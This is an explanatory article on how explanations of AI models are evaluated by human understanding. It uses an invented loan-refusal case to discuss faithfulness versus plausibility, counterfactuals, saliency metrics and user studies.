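# Evaluating explanations of AI by how well people understand them

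## What is an explanation of an AI system, and what does it mean to judge it by human understanding?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The term is recent, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the work to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a sizeable component for explaining its conclusions. Researchers have since built many explanation methods, but they have put much less effort into finding out whether the explanations help people understand the model. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, still describes evaluation in the field as rather technical and too little concerned with users.

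Human-centred evaluation judges an explanation by what it does for its readers. The difficulties lie in deciding what the explanation has to be true to and what would count as understanding it. An invented example helps to separate these two questions.

### A refused loan

Ruth asks a bank for a loan of £10,000. On the form she enters an income of £31,000, existing debts of £6,000, eight months in her present job, one missed card payment in the past year, and her postcode. The bank runs the form through a model that its engineers trained on the records of past borrowers. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely she is to repay. Ruth gets 0.58, but the bank lends only at 0.65 or above. The bank tells her on screen that it has refused the loan because she has been in her job for only eight months.

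If the bank used a short points table, it could give Ruth the table and let her add up her own score. Most modern models are too big for that. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that such a model's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form they can reason with. Secrecy is only part of the problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to see why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

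Specialists disagree about how well even they can understand large models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a team at Anthropic that had long aimed to understand networks fully was moving towards nearer-term safety work. Even if Cammarata turns out to be right, a map of neurons would not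 help Ruth, who needs something much smaller than the model.

### What the bank could show her

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Ruth's might be a short list: postcode strongly against her, existing debts against her, the missed payment slightly against her, income in her favour, time in the job close to zero. For an image, the scores form a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

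LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, produces such lists without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, it searches a family of simple models for the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the original model, *π* measures closeness to the original case, *L* is the weighted squared gap between the outputs of *f* and *g*, and *Ω* is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of features in the list. The penalty serves only to make the list easier for the reader to understand. Because *g* is kept simple, the list describes the model only near Ruth's form, and if the model behaves irregularly even there, no short weighted sum will match it.

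A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if Ruth's debts had been £2,000 instead of £6,000, with everything else the same, the bank would have given her the loan. Wachter and colleagues proposed these explanations to help people subject to automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. But several counterfactuals can be true at once (a different postcode might also have got Ruth the loan), and the smallest change is not always the most useful one to know about. Ruth could use the counterfactual about her debts to improve her next application, and the one about her postcode as grounds for a complaint.

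The bank could also show her similar examples, such as three earlier borrowers whose forms looked much like hers and who stopped repaying. Ruth would then have to work out what the cases have in common. All the explanations so far are local, meaning that they concern one decision. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) also uses a rejected loan application to illustrate the term. A global explanation concerns the model's general patterns. For example, the bank could show a handful of typical applicants, chosen to represent how the model sorts everybody.

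Finally, there is the message Ruth actually received, which the bank had a language model write to put the refusal into ordinary words. If a language model had also assessed the form, this message would be a model self-explanation, which is a reason that a language model writes for its own answer. The model may write that reason after answering, or beforehand as a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Text of this kind is the easiest for Ruth to read but the hardest to vouch for, because a fluent reason may be unconnected to the computation that produced the score. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model of late 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so even an honest-looking chain of thought may omit much of the reasoning.

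### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose the bank's engineers check the message. They change Ruth's time in the job from eight months to ten years and run the form again, and the score stays at 0.58. When they restore the eight months and change only the postcode, the score rises to 0.70. So the message was wrong about the model, although Ruth found it reasonable and the loan officer probably did too.

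Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Ruth's message is plausible but unfaithful, while the attribution list with her postcode at the top is at least roughly faithful but may seem absurd to her. They note that training a system to write explanations by imitating human ones mainly promotes plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

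They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the reason that comes with it. The harm to Ruth is smaller but easy to trace. She stays in her job for another year, applies again, gets the same refusal, and never finds out that she had something to contest.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether an explanation is accurate, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. People's answers therefore measure how plausible the explanation seems. Better task performance doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust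 the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false as a claim about the model.

This is a serious objection to studies that ask people for their opinion of an explanation, but not to studies that ask people to predict what the model will do next, because the experimenter can compare those predictions with the model's real output. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention such prediction tests as a way to measure how well an explanation matches a model's decisions.

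Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation shorter than the model loses information and will mislead about some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. A true explanation can also deceive by leaving something out. Martens and colleagues describe a lender who tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have won approval, but deliberately withholds that being a man would also have been enough.

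### Understanding as something a person can do

Psychologists use the term mental model for the internal picture of how something works that a person relies on to predict what it will do. After reading the message, Ruth has a mental model of the bank's system in which time in a job counts for a lot. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. Fit helps comprehension, but it cannot be the only standard, because Ruth's message fitted her expectations very well. Martens and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor may follow bad advice simply because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believed.

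Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so an evaluator needs signs of it in behaviour. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to treat understanding as a set of abilities, which they sort into six clusters. Their running example is a hiring system, but the clusters carry over to the loan without strain:

- Recognising: Ruth can tell that 0.58 is an estimate of how likely she is to repay, and that it fell short of the bank's threshold.
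- Assessing: she can tell when a decision is unreasonable, for instance because it rests on her postcode.
- Predicting: the loan officer can say roughly what score the next applicant will get before running the form.
- Intervening: Ruth can work backwards from the result she wants to the debt she should pay off, and an engineer can correct the model so that it stops using postcodes.
- Explaining: the officer can set out in their own words which entries mattered and how they combined.
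- Designing: an engineer can specify the parts of such a system and how they work together. Training a neural network and hoping for the best does not qualify.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though the order isn't strict. A programmer who knows nothing about lending may be able to explain exactly how the score was produced but not assess whether it was fair. Prediction needs particular care because, as Speith and colleagues point out, a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what happens in between. A loan officer with ten years in the same job might predict the model very well but not know how to correct it.

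Speith and colleagues treat understanding as a set of abilities because they want an account that researchers can test, and many philosophical accounts offer nothing to measure. They do not claim to have defined understanding in general, and one could object that it is a state of mind and that abilities are only its symptoms. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) notes that there is still no uniform definition, but adopts the abilities account for its own list of requirements. The account is useful for judging explanations because it replaces questions that are too vague to test, such as "Does Ruth understand the model?", with questions that have a right answer, such as "Can Ruth say which change to her form would get her the loan?"

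### With people or without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. By that definition, an evaluation without people is at best indirect. They still allow such evaluations, and they sort evaluations into three levels by how much of the real situation each one keeps.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most realistic of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels, real users do the real task. The bank's loan officers would handle real applications, some with explanations and some without, and the researchers would see whether the officers caught more of the model's mistakes when they had explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to compare the system's explanations with ones that human colleagues write for the same task, which is a demanding standard. These experiments give strong evidence, but they are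 slow and expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Volunteers with no banking experience might look at a shortened loan application and an explanation, then predict the model's decision (forward simulation) or say what would have to change to reverse it (Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation). They might instead choose the better of two explanations, but this is a much weaker test because it only measures preferences. Simplifying the task lets researchers recruit more people and control more of the conditions, but the results may not hold for loan officers.

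Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes some formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in Ruth's attribution list. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or explanation in question, when a method is immature, or when an experiment would be unethical. A researcher can call a shorter list better only if somebody has shown that shorter lists help, and it is easy to skip that step.

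### The 2022 tutorial

Doshi-Velez and Kim came from machine learning. Five years later, a group with more mixed backgrounds gave a tutorial on evaluation with people to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text. It was the only introductory tutorial among the six selected for the 2022 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL, 2022).

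*Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations* (Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a tutorial on how to evaluate explanations of AI predictions. Natural language processing (NLP) had many algorithms for producing such explanations, and an earlier tutorial on them had drawn a large audience, but there was less agreement on how to tell whether the explanations were any good. The methods for finding out came from psychology and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, and few NLP researchers knew either field. The tutorial therefore had teachers from all three fields. Tania Lombrozo of Princeton is a psychologist who studies explanation. Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research and Alison Smith-Renner of Dataminr work on how people interact with AI. Jordan Boyd-Graber, Samuel Carton, Shi Feng and Chenhao Tan came from NLP, though several of them also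 work in human-computer interaction.

The tutorial divides human-centred evaluation into two kinds. The first is studies with human participants, where its presenters urge researchers to move beyond simplified tasks towards the goals of real users. The second compares a model's explanation with explanations people have written. For example, annotators might mark the words that show a film review is positive, and a program then scores how much the model's highlights overlap with theirs.

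This second family does not fit neatly into Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, because people take part only at the start and the scoring then runs without them. It also assumes that people can supply the right explanation. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) doubts this for some tasks, because explaining often takes a deeper understanding than predicting does. The assumption also seems doubtful in Ruth's case. An experienced lender asked to explain the refusal might well have written the message about her eight months in the job, and a comparison with that text would have rewarded the unfaithful reason.

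For studies with participants, the tutorial advises researchers to decide beforehand whom an explanation is for and what that person is trying to do. The goals it names are diagnosing a model, improving decisions, auditing for bias, and calibrating trust, which means matching a person's trust to the model's reliability. *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*, Tan's slides for a lecture from the same spring, pairs five groups of people with their purposes. The right-hand column applies them to the loan.

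| Who | Purpose | What success would look like at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Debugging | An engineer discovers that the score hangs on the postcode, and corrects it |
| Decision makers | Help with a decision | The loan officer can tell which scores to overrule |
| Decision subjects | Appealing a decision, or improving the next one | Ruth knows what to contest, or which debt to pay off |
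| Regulators | Auditing | An inspector can tell whether the model treats groups of applicants fairly |
| Researchers | Scientific understanding | An economist finds a pattern among borrowers that is worth testing elsewhere |

An explanation can succeed in one row and fail in another. Ribeiro and colleagues had a text classifier that was 94% accurate on held-out examples, but a list of influential words revealed that it was telling atheist from Christian posts partly by the word "Posting", a remnant of the message headers. A developer needs to see this. A comparable list of the hundred most important features would not help a rejected loan applicant who, as in an example from Martens and colleagues, would have been approved with $200 more in income. Different rows can also involve conflicting interests. A counterfactual that names the income at which the bank would have lent is useful to the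 applicant, but it discloses a threshold that the bank may prefer to keep secret.

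## Why are automatic scores of explanations not enough?

Most comparisons between explanation methods rely on automatic metrics, scores that a program computes without human participants. A program can score thousands of explanations cheaply, while studies with people are comparatively rare. Researchers usually take a higher score as a sign of a better explanation, but whether that explanation is better for its readers depends on what the program measures.

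### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.90 probability that a photograph shows a goldfish, and a saliency map ranks the pixels by their importance to that output. If the ranking is right, blacking out the top pixels should make the probability fall quickly. *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, turned this idea into the deletion metric. A program removes the pixels a few at a time, most important first, and runs the classifier again after each step. It then plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and calculates the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. With four equal steps, a good map might lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for an area of about 0.23. A poor map might lower it to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, for an area of about 0.54.

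In insertion, the program instead starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and adds the pixels back, again most important first. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

Both metrics work only if the classifier's response to a damaged picture shows how it handled the whole one. But a photograph with a blacked-out region is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the picture is odd, regardless of what evidence the program removed. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the classifier between rounds of removal. This adds damaged pictures to the training data, but the program is then no longer testing the original classifier. The choice of filler also affects the score, because a method that uses black pixels to represent missing information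 has an advantage when the metric also fills the gaps with black.

Removing pixels in order of importance also makes sense only if each part of the picture contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. The assumption fails in ordinary cases. If the photograph shows two goldfish and either would be enough for the classifier, blacking out one hardly changes the probability. A map that ranks that fish first then gets a poor deletion score, even though the classifier used that fish.

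Deletion and insertion can give the same map conflicting scores because they test the classifier on different pictures. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion begins with pictures close to the original, while insertion begins with an arbitrary blank, far from it. Sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, and spread-out maps tend to do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail early. The paper prefers deletion for this reason, but one could also say that deletion tests which pixels the output needs, while insertion tests which pixels are enough to produce it. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on what a saliency map is for, and that this undermines attempts to evaluate one.

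### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the same pair of questions leads to two simpler formulas. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, helped to establish them. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

- comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)
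- sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

An explanation scores well if removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence (high comprehensiveness) and if those words alone nearly reproduce the original output (low sufficiency).

In an invented example, a model labels the film review "Superb and never dull" positive with a probability of 0.95. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "never".

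| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| "never" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

"Never" scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves a review that reads "Superb and dull". "Superb" scores better on sufficiency because, unlike "never", it is positive by itself. Both explanations are true of the model, but they describe different parts of how it reached its answer. An explanation that highlights the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero but doesn't show which words mattered, so researchers have to compare highlights of similar length.

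*ERASER* treats how to measure faithfulness as an open research problem, and later results support this. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called M4, on which common faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another and could rank the same methods in contradictory orders.

### Overlap with a known region

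Another family of metrics compares the explanation with an answer key. In the pointing game, a saliency map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The program keeps only the parts of the map above some brightness and computes

IoU = area shared by the map and the box ÷ total area that the two cover together.

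A stricter localisation score compares a box around the bright part of the map with the object's labelled box, and counts the map as correct if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5. The energy pointing game measures what fraction of the map's total weight lies inside the labelled box, so it needs no brightness cut-off.

All of these scores assume that the model relies on the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that a network may use different features from the ones people use, so a map that highlights the object can get undeserved credit. In a well-known case, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow, miss the box around the animal, and score zero.

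Overlap is a much fairer test when researchers construct the data so that they know what the model must have used. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes such a test, in which researchers randomly labeled written reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles carried any information about the label. A model trained on these reviews was more than 97% accurate. Many people treat a model's attention weights as a record of the words it relies on, but articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than if the weights had been spread at random. Since the model had almost nothing else to use, the overlap score correctly showed that the attention weights were a bad explanation.

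### Sparsity and distance for counterfactuals

A program can check a counterfactual directly by running the changed input through the model. If Ruth's form with £2,000 of debts gets a score of 0.65 or more, the explanation is true of the bank's model. What remains is to decide whether it is a good one, and the usual metrics favour small changes. With *x* for the original form and *x*′ for the changed one:

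- sparsity = the number of entries *i* for which *x*ᵢ ≠ *x*′ᵢ
- proximity = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ|

Lower scores are better for both sparsity and proximity, despite the names. To calculate proximity, the program first has to put the entries on a common scale, or a change of £1,000 would count for far more than a change of one year. Suppose debts in the bank's records range over £40,000 and incomes over £100,000. Lowering Ruth's debts by £4,000 changes one entry, and the distance is 4,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.10. Suppose the bank would also have said yes if her debts had been £1,000 lower and her income £3,000 higher. That changes two entries, but the distance is only 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055. The first counterfactual scores better on sparsity and the second on proximity. Neither score reflects whether Ruth finds it easier to pay off a debt or to get a raise.

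Liedeker and colleagues describe five more metrics in common use.

| Metric | What the program computes | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to the most similar training examples | Lower |
| Diversity | How independent of one another the changed features are | Higher |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new outcome, multiplied by a second model's probability for it | Higher |
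| Trust score | Distance to the nearest examples of any other class, divided by distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class | Higher |
| Completeness | Share of the importance of the model's top features that belongs to the features changed | Higher |

Closeness and the trust score are meant to catch unrealistic cases, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years in the same job. Completeness takes its importance values from a feature attribution method, so any error in that method carries over into the score.

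### Early comparisons with people

None of these formulas takes the reader into account. To find out whether the scores matter to readers, researchers first checked whether they correlated with what people could do. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everybody saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a saliency map, either from Grad-CAM, which highlights the broad regions that count most towards the label, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best supports the label.

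On pictures of everyday things, people made slightly more accurate decisions with Grad-CAM maps that had better overlap scores, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation, and for both methods on pictures of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often decided correctly even when the map missed the object entirely.

They may have recognised the object without help. Another group saw maps from a program that picks out the most eye-catching object in any picture, without using the classifier. They judged 72.1% of the everyday pictures correctly, against 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no map. A task that people can do about as well with a map unrelated to the classifier is a weak test of whether faithful maps help. The correlations also come only from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, so "accuracy" there means how often people accepted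 the label.

Colin and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures along with the classifier's outputs, and most also saw explanations from one of six attribution methods. They then had to predict the classifier's output for new pictures, this time without explanations. The researchers defined the usefulness of a method after *K* training pictures as

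Utility-*K* = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them,

and combined the values for different *K* into a single score, where 1 means no benefit. For the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM scored 1.34 and two other methods also helped reliably. For two families of leaves that untrained people can hardly tell apart, three methods helped, with scores of 1.11 to 1.13. For a standard classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of them did.

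Deletion scores did not predict how useful the explanations were. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and any relationship between the scores and usefulness was slightly negative. The negative slope is weak evidence because there were only 18 data points, from six methods and three tasks, but a good proxy for usefulness should have produced a clear positive slope.

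Colin and colleagues suspect that every method failed on the foxes because a saliency map shows which regions of an image the classifier relied on, but not which features of those regions mattered. A map that highlights the ears, for example, does not show whether their shape, width or colour mattered. Consistent with this, they found that attribution methods became less useful as the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Better deletion scores would not fix this, because even a perfectly faithful map would leave that information out.

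### Three saliency methods, seven metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) studied metrics, abilities and opinions together in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive influences back to individual pixels and tends to produce outlines. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants looked at three pictures with their maps, estimated what percentage of such pictures the classifier labelled correctly, and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

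| Measure | Better when | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (how well importance values track the rise in probability as pixels return) | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
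| Entropy (how widely the map spreads its weight) | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness (how much of the picture the map uses) | Lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Average sensitivity (how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly) | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. The metrics also gave conflicting rankings. Entropy and sparseness are both meant to measure how concise a map is, but they ranked the three methods in opposite orders. Guided Backpropagation was best on deletion and worst on insertion.

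Kares and colleagues compared metric scores with people's estimates within each of the three methods. Only deletion and the energy pointing game were linked to better estimates for some methods and worse estimates for none. Each was linked to better estimates for two methods. Some metrics gave better scores to maps on which people did worse. For example, with Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better on maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, even though the metric rates such maps as worse. These results come from 21 analyses, so some may be due to chance.

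Grad-CAM's lead may also have a simpler explanation. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none behind it. This may have made it easier to see what Grad-CAM's coloured regions referred to, although every participant could see the original picture above the map. Participants also didn't do very well with any of the methods. Even with Grad-CAM, they got 37% of the individual pictures wrong, compared with about half if they had guessed.

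### Setting the correctness by hand

The three studies all compared existing methods, whose maps differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so we can't tell which difference people responded to. They also all used pictures, which people could interpret for themselves instead of relying on the explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by constructing their own explanations.

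In one study, 200 graduates looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. A computer had generated each line at random and then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) at a random place. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so nobody could pick out the added one by eye. A heatmap marked where it was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The participants had to work out for themselves that they should look at the shape of the line under the colour.

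The researchers simulated an AI that followed the peak-or-valley rule without error, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by an exact amount. For some groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, without changing its general appearance. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They worked through 20 practice lines, each followed by the AI's answer, and then 20 test lines without the answer.

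| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Average accuracy on the test (guessing = .500) | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People predicted the AI less accurately when explanations were less correct. Their accuracy was .146 lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and .165 lower at 55%, and both drops were statistically significant. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of two or more answers in 20. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping people to predict the AI. This interpretation calls for caution, because people at 70% were already close to guessing and their accuracy could not fall much further.

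The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from .148 lower to .017 higher, so the data fit both a loss of about three answers in 20 and no loss. The gap between 85% and 100% matters because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much. Their experiment therefore gives no firm basis for predicting whether users will notice when a new method beats an old one by a modest margin.

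The averages also don't show how sharply participants' results were split. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15. Worse explanations reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everybody slightly worse at it.

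Even with a perfect heatmap, most people did not name the rule. When the researchers asked what the AI was using, only 14 of 51 mentioned the peaks and valleys. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have known what to look for but been unable to describe it, since an abstract squiggle is hard to put into words. Others apparently paid attention only to the colours. Across the four groups, 23 people described the highlighted areas but not the line underneath.

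The percentages do not transfer directly to real methods, because Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a single region. A map with a deletion score of 0.7 is not "70% correct" in their sense. Real attributions also have more complicated errors than a sideways shift. Since every group had a heatmap, the experiment cannot show whether the 55% maps were merely useless or led people away from the right part of the line. It does show that a large loss of correctness can ruin an explanation for its readers, and that readers still have to do much of the work themselves when an explanation is fully correct.

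### Counterfactual metrics and people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the seven counterfactual metrics match what people think of the explanations. They generated counterfactuals for three models, which predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. Then 167 people rated 85 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, with about 24 people rating each one.

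Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets, but their direction varied. Several metrics, including sparsity and proximity, correlated negatively with ratings of the mushroom explanations, at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity the significant correlations were positive, at 0.37 to 0.52, and for heart disease none were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. It is hard to be sure of the direction, because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so lower ratings were better. Either way, a metric cannot replace people's opinions if its relation to them depends on the dataset.

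Combining the metrics did not make them good predictors of the ratings. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model. Even the best kind, a random forest, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so weaker links may exist. But a weak link would be of little use to a researcher who hoped to use the metrics instead of a study with people.

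However, these were opinions. Nobody had to predict what the model would do or act on the counterfactual, so the result reflects approval, not understanding. If a reader's opinion disagrees with a metric, the reader may be wrong.

### What people cannot check

This is the best argument for automatic metrics. The bank's engineers showed that the message to Ruth was false by using what amounts to a small deletion test, and no survey of applicants could have shown that.

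Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judgements of faithfulness, and they apply the same objection to answer keys written by people. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should show what caused it. An answer key contains what the model should have used, so that explanation would be scored as wrong. *RISE* argues similarly that deletion and insertion are better tests of cause because they don't involve people.

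Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) provide strong evidence for this view in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the old. In another test, they trained a new network to memorise training images with shuffled labels.

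When the network's parameters were made random, the maps from Grad-CAM and from plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel would alter the output, changed as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained model. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. A person who saw a neatly outlined bird under the label "bird" would take the map for a good explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warn that visual inspection can favour compelling pictures that have little to do with the model.

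Guided Backpropagation, which failed the sanity checks, scored best on most of the metrics in the study by Kares and colleagues, so two kinds of computed test had opposite results for the same method. Grad-CAM, which passed the sanity checks, helped people most. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of sanity checks depend on the task and the data, which is a reason for caution about them too. In redesigned tests, where each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced visibly different maps for a random network.

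### Where the metrics belong

A computed test is most reliable when it rejects an explanation. If a map stays the same after the model's learned parameters are randomized, an engineer should not use it to debug that model, however much people like it. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can respond to the parameters and still misrepresent them. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their checks as a first step before using a method rather than a full evaluation of it.

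That makes metrics suitable for weeding out bad explanations before people see them, but not for choosing between the rest by small differences in score. The experiment by Baer and colleagues suggests that correctness has to fall a fair amount before readers are clearly worse off, but no one yet knows how correct existing methods are on that scale, because the answer changes with the metric. If a new method lowers a deletion score from 0.13 to 0.07, we can't tell from those numbers whether any user will understand the model better. A test with people could settle this, and for simple tasks it is inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50.

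## What do people look for in an explanation?

The cap on the number of features in a LIME list and the sparsity score for counterfactuals both rest on a guess that readers want short explanations. Philosophers and psychologists studied what people want from explanations long before anyone had to explain a neural network, mostly with examples of fires, illnesses and other people's behaviour. They have found several recurring preferences. Some lead people towards true or useful explanations, but others look more like biases, which a designer might do better to resist.

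### Why this rather than that

Somebody once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he answered, "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil.

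The philosopher Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that a cause can explain an event against one foil, or alternative, but not against another. Suppose there is a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, but the government's failure to store food might.

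Lipton asks what a cause must do to answer a question of the form "Why E rather than F?". One proposal is to explain why E happened and add that E ruled out F. This fails whenever E and F could both have happened. For example, we can ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis (a late result of untreated syphilis), but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from developing it too.

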